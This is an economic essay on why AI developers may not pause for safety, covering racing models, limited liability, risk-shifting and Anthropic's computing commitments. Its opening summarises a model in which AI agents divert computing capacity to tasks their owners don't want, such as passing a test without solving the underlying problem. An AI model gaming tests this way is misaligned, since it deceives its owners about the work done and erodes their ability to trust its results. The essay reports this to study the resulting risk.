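In an economy with very many firms, each one adds a negligible amount to the risk. Pinter (2026) models this case in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a study from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The firms in the model use AI agents, programs that act with some independence. These agents divert part of their computing capacity to tasks that their owners don't want, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the more likely a "common loss" that destroys part of everyone's output.

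Each owner considers how much it would lose but treats the probability of the loss as fixed, because its own agents barely affect it. This fixed-odds assumption is accurate for each owner alone but wrong for all of them together. In one of Pinter's numerical examples, firms install 1 unit of AI capacity when 0.86 would be best for human welfare. Part of the excess comes from effects on wages, and the rest from risk that no owner takes into account. The result can reverse with two sectors, because more AI in one may draw agents in the other back to useful work.

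Investors in the model take the danger into account, but the probability of the loss does not affect what they will pay for a claim on a given amount of output. The loss would shrink their dividends, but it would also make them poorer, so they would value each dollar more. Under Pinter's assumption about how people value money, these two effects cancel exactly. They would not cancel in an extinction, because nobody would be left to value the remaining dollars more.

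To get rough magnitudes, Pinter asked four language models, three times each, for plausible inputs. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity and that the common loss has a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of happening over a year. If it happened, people would keep 80% to 90% of their income. The language models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which gave probabilities of about 68% and 83%. These are AI models' guesses about a partial loss, so we can't use them to estimate the probability of extinction. There are also few enough frontier developers that each adds a noticeable amount of risk, so a model with countless tiny firms understates how much each developer's decisions matter.

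### Whether rivals would follow

The case against pausing alone is much weaker if a pause by the leader makes its rivals slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each change speed at any time, from a stop to a sprint. In one outcome, the leading firm races until its capabilities are a certain distance beyond what is known to be safe, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. The leader can benefit from pausing alone because its rival also wants to avoid disaster and may not take full advantage of the pause. But under other conditions, the only possible outcome is that both firms race permanently.

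Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can gain by committing to caution, provided its rivals believe it. The rivals should then slow down too, which can leave everyone better off.

In the two-company example, pausing is worth $8.18 million to an owner if the rival follows and $5.67 million if it doesn't, while continuing is worth $8 million. The owner would need to be about 93% sure that the rival would follow for pausing to be the better choice. But a company could announce a short pause and resume if nobody joined it. If a failed attempt lowers survival value by 2% and leaves the extinction probability at 20%, the owner needs to be only 47% sure. However, a rival who knows that the company will soon give up has less reason to join.

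A pause might also prompt governments to act. A leading company's warnings are more believable if it gives up revenue, and a rule that binds everyone would mean it doesn't have to stop alone. This may be why some developers ask for regulation while spending billions to compete. Bueno de Mesquita suggests in the UChicago Harris account that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

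If the danger is great enough, a player may want to stop even if nobody follows. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states and finds that above certain thresholds of catastrophic risk, a state does best to pause even if its rival keeps racing. In that model, catastrophe can be worse than losing the race. A shareholder who counts only money treats extinction as no worse than bankruptcy, so the risk would have to be higher before she wanted to pause.

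### Companies that think they are safer than their rivals

A company may also believe that its pause would raise the probability of extinction, because a more careless competitor would take the lead. If pausing would raise that probability from 20% to 22%, even someone who cared only about human survival would want the company to continue.

In Tan's model, a player who thinks its own AGI is more likely to be aligned than its rival's gains an extra D(π<sub>self</sub> − π<sub>rival</sub>) from deploying first, where D is the loss from ruin and π is the probability of alignment. Tan calls this the saviour premium. If the player puts those probabilities at 80% for its own AGI and 70% for its rival's, and ruin would be a $2 trillion loss, the premium is $200 billion. The player would then spend $100 billion to deploy an AGI that earned nothing, to keep the rival from going first. The premium grows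 with the size of the loss the player expects from ruin.

Tan attributes versions of this reasoning to Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the heads of three competing developers. At most one of them can be right that his own company is the safest, and his position would look the same to him as the others' positions look to them. If the safest company shared its safety research, it could reduce its saviour premium without giving up its lead. If sharing raised a rival's chance of alignment from 70% to 80%, the company would have no premium left. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes this kind of collaboration as a way to avoid a race to the bottom.

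### Investors who own several rivals

Some investors own shares in more than one developer. Google, for example, builds the Gemini models and has invested in Anthropic. In the two-company example, an investor with a $10 million stake in each company would expect $16 million in total if both continue, $15.4 million if one pauses and $16.4 million if both pause. She no longer faces a prisoner's dilemma, because if one company broke the agreement, she would lose more on the other than she gained. Tan finds something similar for a treaty that makes the winner share its prize. If the loser receives half, neither player gains by being first.

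This is a good reason to expect large, diversified funds to be friendlier to a joint pause than founders or staff, whose wealth is mostly in one company, but not to expect them to be very friendly. The investor above gains only about 2%, and only because the joint pause halves the risk. She may also have few votes, as holders of Anthropic's Class A stock do. Competition authorities could reasonably be suspicious of shareholders who ask rival companies to slow down together, since a cartel could be organised the same way. Pinter finds a comparable ambiguity when a single controller directs the AI agents of many firms. The controller takes more of the common risk into account but also gains by holding down wages, so the agents may divert either less capacity or more.

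### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

The models give different results largely because they make different assumptions about how rivals behave, and there is little evidence about this. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, and drew on economic theory and other industries instead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates that a leader who starts six months ahead can pause for about a year before its follower overtakes it. But the paper assumes the 12-month catch-up time, so the result should not reassure a company that is thinking of stopping.

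Researchers could compare rivals' training runs and release dates after a pause with what the rivals had planned before it. The most useful case would be a company that stopped because of a problem in its own systems, because rivals might have slowed down anyway if a public disaster had frightened the whole industry. Researchers could also use customer records to measure how quickly a paused company loses business and whether the customers come back. If rivals kept to their plans and most customers left for good, a unilateral pause would be about as futile and expensive as Tan's model implies.

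To check a company's claim to be safer, outside testers would have to run the same tests on its models and its rivals' before release. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities, so testers may do better to report where safeguards fail than how close each company is to winning. Researchers could also check whether diversified investors vote for safety proposals more often than shareholders who own only one developer.

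## Limited liability: where the comparison with extinction holds and where it breaks

Even a company with no rivals may do too little to prevent a disaster, because limited liability caps what its shareholders can lose. Extinction seems to create the same problem. In both cases, shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, however much harm everyone else suffers. If the problems were the same, a law that made shareholders pay for all the damage their companies do would solve both.

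### How limited liability caps an owner's loss

Suppose a company has assets A and no debts, and a court orders it to pay damages D. Its shareholders are left with

max(A − D, 0),

which means A − D or zero, whichever is larger. If a company with $10 billion does $4 billion of damage, its shareholders keep $6 billion. If it does $10 billion of damage, they keep nothing. If it does $100 billion, they also keep nothing, and the victims receive $90 billion less than the court awarded them. (If the company has borrowed money, its lenders bear some of the loss too, which gives shareholders a further reason to gamble.)

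Lawyers call people and companies *judgment-proof* if they can't pay for the harm they might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) works out how this affects their behaviour. Someone with $30,000 loses all of it whether an accident costs his victims $30,000 or $100,000, so he spends too little on precautions. He may also take up a dangerous business that he would have avoided if he expected to pay for all the harm. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

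Suppose an AI company has $10 billion in assets, and there is a 1% chance that its next model does $100 billion of harm. A precaution that costs $0.5 billion would prevent this. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the precaution is worth twice its cost to society. But the company can lose only its $10 billion in assets, so avoiding a 1% chance of that loss is worth just $0.1 billion to it. Its shareholders end up with $9.5 billion if it takes the precaution and $9.9 billion on average if it doesn't, so the company doesn't take it. If the possible harm were $1 trillion, the precaution would be worth 20 times its cost to society, but still only $0.1 billion to the company. The company would need at least $50 billion in assets for the precaution to pay for itself.

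These figures assume *strict liability*, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a *negligence* rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care, and Shavell shows that this reduces the problem. Suppose another precaution costs $80 million and halves the chance of disaster, from 1% to 0.5%. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the company only about $50 million, because the company still pays if the disaster happens. Under negligence, if a court would accept the precaution as proper care, taking it removes the company's liability altogether. That is worth $100 million to the company, so it takes the precaution. This works only if courts can decide what proper care would have been, which could be difficult with a new kind of AI model.

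The cap matters less for very valuable companies. Anthropic's shareholders had about $2 trillion to lose after its first day of trading, so they would bear all of a $100 billion loss and would want the company to spend $0.5 billion to prevent it. At $10 million per life, damages would exceed the value of the shares only if more than 200,000 people died. But victims could probably collect much less than $2 trillion, because most of that value depends on expected future profits, and customers and investors might well leave a company that had just killed 200,000 people.

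### What happens when the cap moves

A valuable company can still reduce what it has at stake by putting dangerous work into a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. Limited liability then protects the parent company just as it protects an individual shareholder. In the United States, the Superfund law lets the Environmental Protection Agency make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. The average cleanup cost for sites on its priority list is about $43 million. If a subsidiary could not pay, courts in some regions used to hold its parent liable if the parent had had the power to control it. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court narrowed this rule, making a parent liable as a site's operator only if it had run the site itself.

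The ruling gave parents new protection in the regions that had used the broad rule and changed little in the regions that already used a narrow one. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups using data on 6,953 parent companies, allowing for differences between parents and between the chemicals that plants used. Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection put 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground relative to the others and made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes that would have reduced pollution. Their output and employment barely changed, so the extra pollution seems to have come from taking less care rather than from making more goods.

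The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances. This fits the explanation, since a parent's liability matters only if its subsidiary can't pay. Akey and Appel also found that shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the time the Court heard arguments in the case, which suggests investors valued the protection.

A similar effect appears among nineteenth-century bankers, whose own property was at risk if their banks failed. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied New England between 1867 and 1880, when new laws put a wife's property beyond the reach of her husband's creditors. The laws applied only to new marriages, so otherwise similar bankers could have different amounts at stake depending on when they married. Banks whose managers married after a law borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent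 loans, and took longer to admit their losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873–78. The effects were strongest among bankers whose liability had fallen most, which would be harder to explain if men who married later were simply bolder.

Texas, by contrast, effectively raised the cap in 2001, when it required oil and gas drillers to buy insurance against damage that they could not pay for themselves. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared small drillers, which could previously have escaped large claims through bankruptcy, with large ones, which had enough assets to pay. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers broke water protection rules noticeably less often after the law took effect, while large drillers' record did not change much.

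Part of that improvement came from careless drillers leaving the business. The small firms with the worst environmental records closed, and Boomhower found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Stricter liability might similarly reduce the number of companies that build frontier AI models. Having fewer companies would be a further benefit if more competitors mean less caution, as the racing models predict, but it would also leave more power with the companies that remained.

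In all three studies, people take more risk when somebody else will bear the loss, but the losses are fairly ordinary ones, such as bad loans and leaking wells. Insurers and courts have seen many of these and can price them. It is much less certain how far a change in liability would affect precautions against a disaster that has never happened and that managers may regard as too unlikely to plan for.

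### Why the law limits liability, and the case for unlimited liability

The main defence of limited liability is that it lets people invest in companies they don't run. Suppose every shareholder could owe all the damages a company failed to pay. An investor with small stakes in 500 companies would be risking everything she owned on each of them, so she would probably buy shares in only a few and watch those closely. She would also need to know how rich the other shareholders were, since she would have to pay for those who could not. A share would be riskier for a rich buyer than for a poor one, making it hard for a stock exchange to set a single price. Limited liability removes these difficulties. Simkovic (2018), in *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown*, adds that it helps cautious people to invest in businesses whose risks they only partly understand, and so may support economic growth.

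This is a strong argument against making each shareholder liable for the full damages, but liability can also be divided among them. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, propose that shareholders pay in proportion to their holdings. (A tort is a wrongful harm, such as an injury or pollution, for which the victim can sue.) In their example, a fire at a hotel does $200 million more damage than the hotel company can pay for. An investor with 5% of the shares would owe $10 million, whereas she could owe all $200 million if each shareholder were liable for the full amount. Under the proportional rule, what she owes does not depend on how rich the other shareholders are, so investors can diversify and trade without investigating one another.

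Lenders and suppliers can charge a company more, or refuse to deal with it, if they worry that it won't pay them. People who live downstream of a chemical plant can't protect themselves this way. Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore keep limited liability for debts that a company takes on by contract and remove it only for torts. They argue that some small, dangerous firms would close under their rule, and that this would be an advantage because the victims of these firms are in effect subsidising them.

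The reform could matter even if damages rarely bankrupt large public companies, because limited liability can reduce what victims receive without a bankruptcy. If a company with $3 billion does $10 billion of damage, its victims may settle for $2.5 billion, because they could never collect more than $3 billion and might lose in court. The company then survives, and nobody counts it as a case where limited liability mattered. Hansmann and Kraakman also point to asbestos, which bankrupted eleven major companies between 1982 and 1991. One of them, Johns-Manville, set up a $1.7 billion fund for victims, which ran out after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims. The remaining claims were worth an estimated $6 billion.

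Proportional liability would have helped those victims only if the shareholders had money to pay them. In the example of the AI company, damages exceed assets by $90 billion. Someone with $100,000 of its shares would lose them and owe another $900,000, which most people don't have. If the shareholders could together pay $20 billion beyond their shares, the disaster would cost them $30 billion. Preventing a 1% chance of that is worth $0.3 billion to them, so the company would still skip the $0.5 billion precaution. It would take the precaution only if its shareholders could pay at least $40 billion beyond their shares. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that unlimited liability only replaces the limit set by the company's bankruptcy with one set by the shareholder's own.

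Shareholders might also try to escape liability by selling their shares to people with no money as soon as trouble appeared. To prevent this, Hansmann and Kraakman would charge whoever holds the shares when victims file their claims, or when managers learn that claims are very likely, if that happens first. An investor who bought early and sold before anyone saw the danger would owe nothing. However, buyers should pay less for shares in a company they think is dangerous, so the danger could still cost her money.

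Collecting from thousands of scattered shareholders would be slow and expensive. LoPucki argues in *Against Limited Liability* that proportional liability would take thousands of lawsuits, and proposes charging the people who controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act, whether or not they own shares. Glynn argues in *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability* for holding top corporate officers responsible. Either approach would fit Anthropic better than shareholder liability in one respect, because the founders who run the company would be charged and not the holders of its Class A stock.

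But those founders may have little besides their shares with which to pay victims. If a founder has $10 billion, 90% of it in the company's shares, he loses $9 billion when a disaster bankrupts the company, and unlimited liability lets victims claim only the remaining $1 billion. Making officers liable might therefore work better at a bank or a chemical company, where managers are more likely to own houses and savings worth a lot compared with their shares.

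Estimates of what limited liability costs society are too rough to settle the argument. LoPucki puts the cost at 20% of national income. Simkovic puts all known harm that businesses impose on others at between 5% and 20%, and much of it, such as legal pollution by solvent companies, would continue if shareholders were fully liable. Hansmann and Kraakman concluded in 1991 that the merits of their rule depended on facts nobody had established, though they thought the burden of proof now lay with defenders of limited liability.

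### Why unlimited liability would not prevent extinction

In September 2026, a contributor to an online forum applied the idea to AI, suggesting that lawmakers could designate a company with a sufficiently terrible record as an "unlimited liability corporation". Victims could then pursue the personal assets of its chief executive, finance chief and other decision-makers, and perhaps those of its employees and shareholders. The contributor did not want such a law, but hoped that executives would build more cautiously if they could imagine one.

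Another forum member objected that the US Constitution forbids *bills of attainder*, laws that declare a particular person or group guilty and punish them, often without a trial. A law that singled out one company for its past actions would come very close to being one. The objection seems right, but it applies to how the proposal picks its target, not to unlimited liability in general. Congress could pass a law in advance that covered every company and left courts to decide who had caused the harm. Hansmann and Kraakman's rule would work this way.

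A more serious difficulty is that the proposal works only if some people survive. Its examples are AI systems that kill a million, 50 million or a billion people, after which the survivors take revenge. Fear of revenge could influence an executive who expects to live through the disaster, but it can't affect how he views extinction, because there would be no lawmakers left to designate the company, no victims to sue it, no court to hear them and no executive to pay.

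The owner's loss is limited in both cases, but for different reasons. In bankruptcy the law sets the limit, and lawmakers can raise it by making shareholders pay more. After extinction nobody can collect anything from anyone, whatever the law said.

Suppose the $10 billion AI company has a 1% chance of causing the $100 billion disaster, which people survive, and a separate 1% chance of killing everyone. Suppose also that its shareholders are rich enough to pay any damages in full. The table shows how much they would save on average from different precautions, counting only money.

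| What the precaution prevents | Saving with limited liability | Saving with unlimited liability |
|---|---|---|
| The $100 billion disaster only | $0.1bn | $1.0bn |
| Extinction only | $0.1bn | $0.1bn |
| Both | $0.2bn | $1.1bn |

If each precaution costs $0.5 billion, a company with limited liability buys none of them. With unlimited liability, it would buy the precaution against the survivable disaster, but still not one that prevents only extinction. Limited liability therefore explains why companies do too little to prevent large disasters that people survive, but it is only an analogy for why they do too little to prevent extinction. The analogy describes the owner's incentives well but is misleading about the remedy, because repealing limited liability would not give the owner a reason to prevent extinction.

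The last row of the table gives the best argument for trying unlimited liability anyway. If the same safety work prevents both survivable disasters and extinction, owners who fear being sued over a survivable disaster will unintentionally pay for protection against extinction too. But a company worried mainly about lawsuits would look first for the harms that lawyers could most easily trace back to it.

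Bankruptcy also leaves other people who can help. Kelli Norfleet, a bankruptcy lawyer, explains in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026) that after oil companies go bankrupt in Texas, there is often little money left for the environmental damage: "If the money is gone, the money is gone." She adds that one then has to look for other sources to cover the cost. These are often taxpayers, who are still there to pay, even if unwillingly.

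Lawmakers can also learn from a disaster they survive. In Simkovic's account, people inside an industry usually notice a danger first, then near misses and small losses build up until the losses are large enough that the public demands regulation or compulsory insurance. This process can be very slow. Britain began to industrialise in the late eighteenth century, but American researchers started to study the effects of air pollution on health only in the 1950s, after several severe episodes, and federal regulation followed in the 1970s. To prevent extinction, lawmakers would have to act before the large loss, using only what near misses and the companies' own staff could reveal.

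Unlimited liability might even discourage some useful precautions. Suppose a safeguard would replace the company's 1% chance of killing everyone with a further 1% chance of the $100 billion disaster. The safeguard makes no financial difference to owners with limited liability, but with unlimited liability it costs them $0.9 billion on average, because they would survive and owe $90 billion. Almost any owner would still want the safeguard because it might save her life, but it would be against her financial interest.

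## Risk-shifting: when shareholders gamble with other people's losses

Limited liability can also hurt lenders, even though they chose to deal with the company. Suppose a company owes its lenders $80 million and has to choose between two projects. A safe project would make the company worth $100 million. A risky one would make it worth either $150 million or $30 million, with equal odds.

| | Shareholders | Creditors | Total |
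|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | $20m | $80m | $100m |
| Risky project succeeds | $70m | $80m | $150m |
| Risky project fails | $0 | $30m | $30m |
| Risky project on average | $35m | $55m | $90m |

The risky project is worth $10 million less on average, but shareholders prefer it because they gain $15 million while the creditors lose $25 million. *Risk-shifting* is when shareholders choose a riskier project because they keep the gains while creditors bear part of the losses. Michael Jensen and William Meckling used this argument in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) to explain why entrepreneurs don't fund large companies almost entirely with loans. Nobody would lend $100 million to a business whose owner had put in $10,000, because the owner would pursue the largest possible payoff, however unlikely.

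These shareholders' choice depends on how much the company owes. If it owed less than $50 million, they would choose the safe project, because they would bear enough of the loss themselves. With no debt, they would be choosing between $100 million and an average of $90 million.

### Shares as options

Staff stock options are one kind of *call option*, a right to buy something later at a fixed price. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes pointed out in *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities* (1973) that shares in an indebted company work the same way. When a debt of $80 million falls due, the shareholders can pay it and keep the company, or they can leave the company to the lenders. They end up with max(A − D, 0), the same formula as when the company owes damages, but D is now the debt.

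Options are worth more when prices are less predictable, because the holder profits from a large rise and can walk away after a large fall. Robert Merton's *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt* (1974) worked out what this costs lenders. Suppose a company is worth $100 million today and owes $80 million in a year, ignoring interest. If its annual volatility (roughly, how far its value typically moves in a year) is 20%, the Black–Scholes formula values the shares at about $21 million and the debt at $79 million. If the volatility is 60%, the company is still worth $100 million, but the shares are worth about $33 million and the debt $67 million.

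### Gambling for resurrection

Shareholders have the most to gain from a gamble when the company is about to fail. Suppose the company owes $80 million but is worth only $70 million. If it plays safe, the lenders take everything. A reckless project offers a 10% chance that the company will be worth $120 million and a 90% chance that it will be worth $40 million. This project loses $22 million on average, but it gives shareholders a 10% chance of getting $40 million when they would otherwise get nothing. Economists call this *gambling for resurrection*.

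Many American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent money for homes, were in this position in the early 1980s. They had made long-term loans at fixed rates, and after interest rates rose, they were paying depositors more than borrowers paid them. The federal government insured the deposits, so depositors had little reason to care what the associations did with the money. *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (Curry and Shibut, 2000) estimates that the crisis had cost taxpayers about $124 billion by the end of 1999, though high interest rates and falling property prices caused much of the damage.

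### What companies near failure do

Benjamin Esty's *Organizational Form and Risk Taking in the Savings and Loan Industry* (1997) compares savings and loans owned by shareholders with *mutuals*, which are owned by their depositors. A mutual's owners are also its main creditors, so they have less to gain from a gamble at creditors' expense. The savings and loans with shareholders had more variable profits in the 1980s and held more risky assets. Mutuals that switched to shareholder ownership also took more risk afterward, which suggests that the difference didn't arise only because bolder managers preferred to work for shareholders.

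Assaf Eisdorfer looked for risk-shifting in 40 years of data on American companies in *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms* (2008). Healthy companies usually invest less when the future becomes more uncertain. Financially distressed companies invested more, and their investments produced less value when uncertainty was high. This fits risk-shifting, although total investment is an indirect measure of how much risk a company takes.

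Erik Gilje measured risk more directly in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (2016), because oil and gas companies report spending on exploration, which may find nothing, separately from spending on wells in known fields. He studied changes in debt burden that the companies had not chosen. Companies that came closer to financial distress moved away from exploration, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The reduction was greatest at companies with bank loans, debt that fell due soon and strict loan conditions. Andrade and Kaplan (1998), in *How Costly Is Financial (Not Economic) Distress?*, also found no evidence of risk-shifting at 31 companies that got into trouble after borrowing heavily for buyouts.

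These results are easier to reconcile if risk-shifting depends on whether creditors are paying attention. Insured depositors were not paying attention, while banks closely watch the oil companies they lend to and can demand their money back. Risk-shifting is probably not something indebted companies generally do.

### How lenders protect themselves

Lenders use *covenants*, conditions in a loan agreement that limit what the borrower can do. A covenant might require a company to keep its debt below three times its annual earnings, or forbid it from selling its main factory. If the company breaks a covenant, the lender can usually demand early repayment or renegotiate the loan on stricter terms.

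Lenders can also charge for the risk in advance. If they expect the company in the first example to choose the risky project, they will pay only $55 million for its promise of $80 million. The shareholders then have $55 million in cash and shares worth $35 million, or $90 million. They would have had $100 million if they could have convinced lenders that they would choose the safe project. Jensen and Meckling concluded that owners bear the cost of their own incentive to shift risk onto lenders, which gives them a reason to agree to covenants.

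Managers may also refuse to gamble because bankruptcy could end their careers. Stuart Gilson found in *Management Turnover and Financial Distress* (1989) that 52% of companies in default, bankruptcy or debt restructuring replaced a senior manager in any given year. None of those who left worked for another exchange-listed company for at least three years. But managers with a lot of stock options have more to gain from a gamble.

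### Does a pause fit the pattern?

When an AI company decides whether to pause, the public seems to be in a position similar to creditors'. Shareholders collect most of the company's profits if the technology succeeds, but other people bear most of the harm if it goes catastrophically wrong. Unlike creditors, the public hasn't lent the company money, so it can't charge a higher interest rate when the company takes more risk or use a covenant to intervene. Of the three restraints on ordinary risk-shifting, only managers' concern for their own futures still applies.

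The comparison does not hold when the company has no debt. Its owners then bear the whole loss of the company's value, so they have no reason to prefer a gamble to a safe project that is worth more on average. They may still choose a project that does great harm to everyone else. Suppose a debt-free company can either take $100 million for certain or choose a project that is equally likely to be worth $150 million or $60 million, and the worse outcome would also cost the public $1 billion. The owners choose the project because it is worth $105 million to them on average, and they ignore the expected public loss of $500 million. They would do the same if the project gave them exactly $105 million and cost the public exactly $500 million, with no risk at all. The public's loss is therefore an externality, not the result of risk-shifting in the strict sense, which requires someone with a fixed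 claim on the company.

The distinction affects which remedies could work. Banking regulators reduce risk-shifting by making shareholders fund more of the bank themselves. The same rule for AI companies would protect their lenders, but it would leave the harm to the public out of the owners' calculation. (People whom a company injures become its creditors once they win in court, so the judgment-proof problem is close to risk-shifting against lenders who never agreed to lend.)

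Debt can still affect how owners view a pause. Suppose a pause cuts the probability of extinction from 20% to 15%. If humanity survives, the company will be worth $100 million without the pause and $95 million with it. The table compares a company with no debt to one that owes $80 million.

| | The company continues | The company pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Owners, if there is no debt | $80.00m | $80.75m |
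| Owners, if there is $80m of debt | $16.00m | $12.75m |
| Lenders, if there is $80m of debt | $64.00m | $68.00m |

Without debt, the owners gain slightly from the pause, but with debt they lose about a fifth of their expected wealth, because they pay the whole cost of the pause while the lenders get most of the benefit of survival. Economists call this form of the problem *debt overhang*. The indebted owners would want the pause only if it cost less than about $1.2 million, compared with $5.9 million for owners without debt. A lender who understood this might offer a lower interest rate to a borrower who promised to be careful.

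### How binding Anthropic's computing commitments are

AI developers have agreed to pay large sums for chips and data centres that they will use in future. When a company must pay whether or not it uses the equipment, the supplier's claim comes before the shareholders', much as a lender's does. These agreements differ from loans in that the company gets the use of the equipment in return and usually pays only once the supplier delivers it.

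Reported totals for Anthropic's computing commitments vary because they include different things. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported that in September 2026 Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, about 80% of it non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. Anthropic's October prospectus left the total blank. MarketWatch then estimated $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explained that this figure combined firm commitments with spending that might never happen.

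Anthropic's amendment of 10 November filled in the figure it had left blank. The company had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* noted that agreements without a fixed price could add another $150 billion to $175 billion.

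Anthropic could leave some of its largest agreements much more easily than others. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) and CNA's report give these terms.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn, to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110bn, to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
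| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn, from November 2026 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161bn | No, except after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn, into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from March 2027 |

The company told investors in the prospectus that CNA describes, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." But it could leave the SpaceX agreement, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, according to the Hindustan Times. Cancelling would then save about $37 billion a year.

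Some of the other commitments may also never have to be paid. Infobae reported that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total in the 2 November version was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. That leaves about $680 billion that looks firm. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) points out that payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft begin only as they hand over capacity. A data centre that opens late would therefore delay payment.

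### Could a long pause bring Anthropic close to default?

Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its public share sale then brought in about $79.4 billion, as the Hindustan Times reported, and it arranged to sell another $26 billion of stock privately to business partners. These amounts total about $237 billion before fees.

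Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic expects a total of $451.6 billion to fall due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Payments from October 2027 to the end of 2030 would therefore average about $117 billion a year. Revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, a pace of $68 billion a year.

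Anthropic needs some of that revenue for costs other than payments to suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reported that the company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on computing. Its operating loss was $693 million, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Its other costs therefore came to about half of revenue. If that proportion stays the same and the company raises no more money and cancels nothing, its cash would last as follows.

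| Yearly revenue from October 2026 | Cash left after one year | Cash runs out |
|---|---|---|
| $68bn (stays at the third-quarter pace) | $200bn | Early 2030 |
| $34bn (half) | $183bn | Mid-2029 |
| $17bn (a quarter) | $175bn | Spring 2029 |

On these figures, a pause of six months or a year would not bring Anthropic close to default, even if it lost half its revenue immediately. The calculation is rough, because salaries and rent would not fall in proportion to sales, while some other costs are share payments to staff, which use no cash. The company could also cancel the SpaceX agreement or sell more stock. A pause of several years would be much more dangerous. To cover $117 billion a year from its own sales, Anthropic would need revenue of about $234 billion, nearly three and a half times the third-quarter pace, and it is unlikely to reach that with old models.

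Customers could also leave quickly. Most pay by usage, and the five largest account for about a quarter of revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Even without a pause, the company has warned that it may need more financing sooner than it expects, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*.

The first months of a pause might improve the company's finances. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two-thirds of the company's computing costs in the first half of the year went to training, research and internal use, and customers wanted more capacity than it could supply. In the third quarter, the company bought about $5 billion of computing at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, and made an operating loss of $567 million. If it stopped training, it could use some of the freed capacity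 to serve customers and buy less at short notice. This would help only while customers still wanted its existing models.

### Contracts that penalise slow growth

Ordinary covenants limit how much risk a borrower can take, but some of Anthropic's financing becomes more expensive if the company grows too slowly. Anthropic can pay some of its Broadcom leases by issuing up to $42 billion of *convertible notes*, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The interest rate is 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. On the full $42 billion, the increase would add $1.7 billion a year. Broadcom could also convert the notes at 85% of the market price, which would reduce other shareholders' portion of the company. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according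 to Rijo's (2026) *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

These terms are reasonable protection for an investor who worries about being repaid. But a pause could make Anthropic miss a revenue target, and as far as the published accounts show, the terms make no exception for a company that slows down for safety. Lenders who wanted to encourage caution could suspend the targets during a pause that outside experts had judged necessary.

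Guarantees may also make lenders less watchful, much as deposit insurance made creditors less watchful in the savings and loan crisis. In a separate $63 billion deal, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will make up the difference between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the amount outstanding. If $60 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion instead of $40 billion. The guarantee covers only part of the lenders' losses, and it gives Broadcom good reason to watch Anthropic itself.

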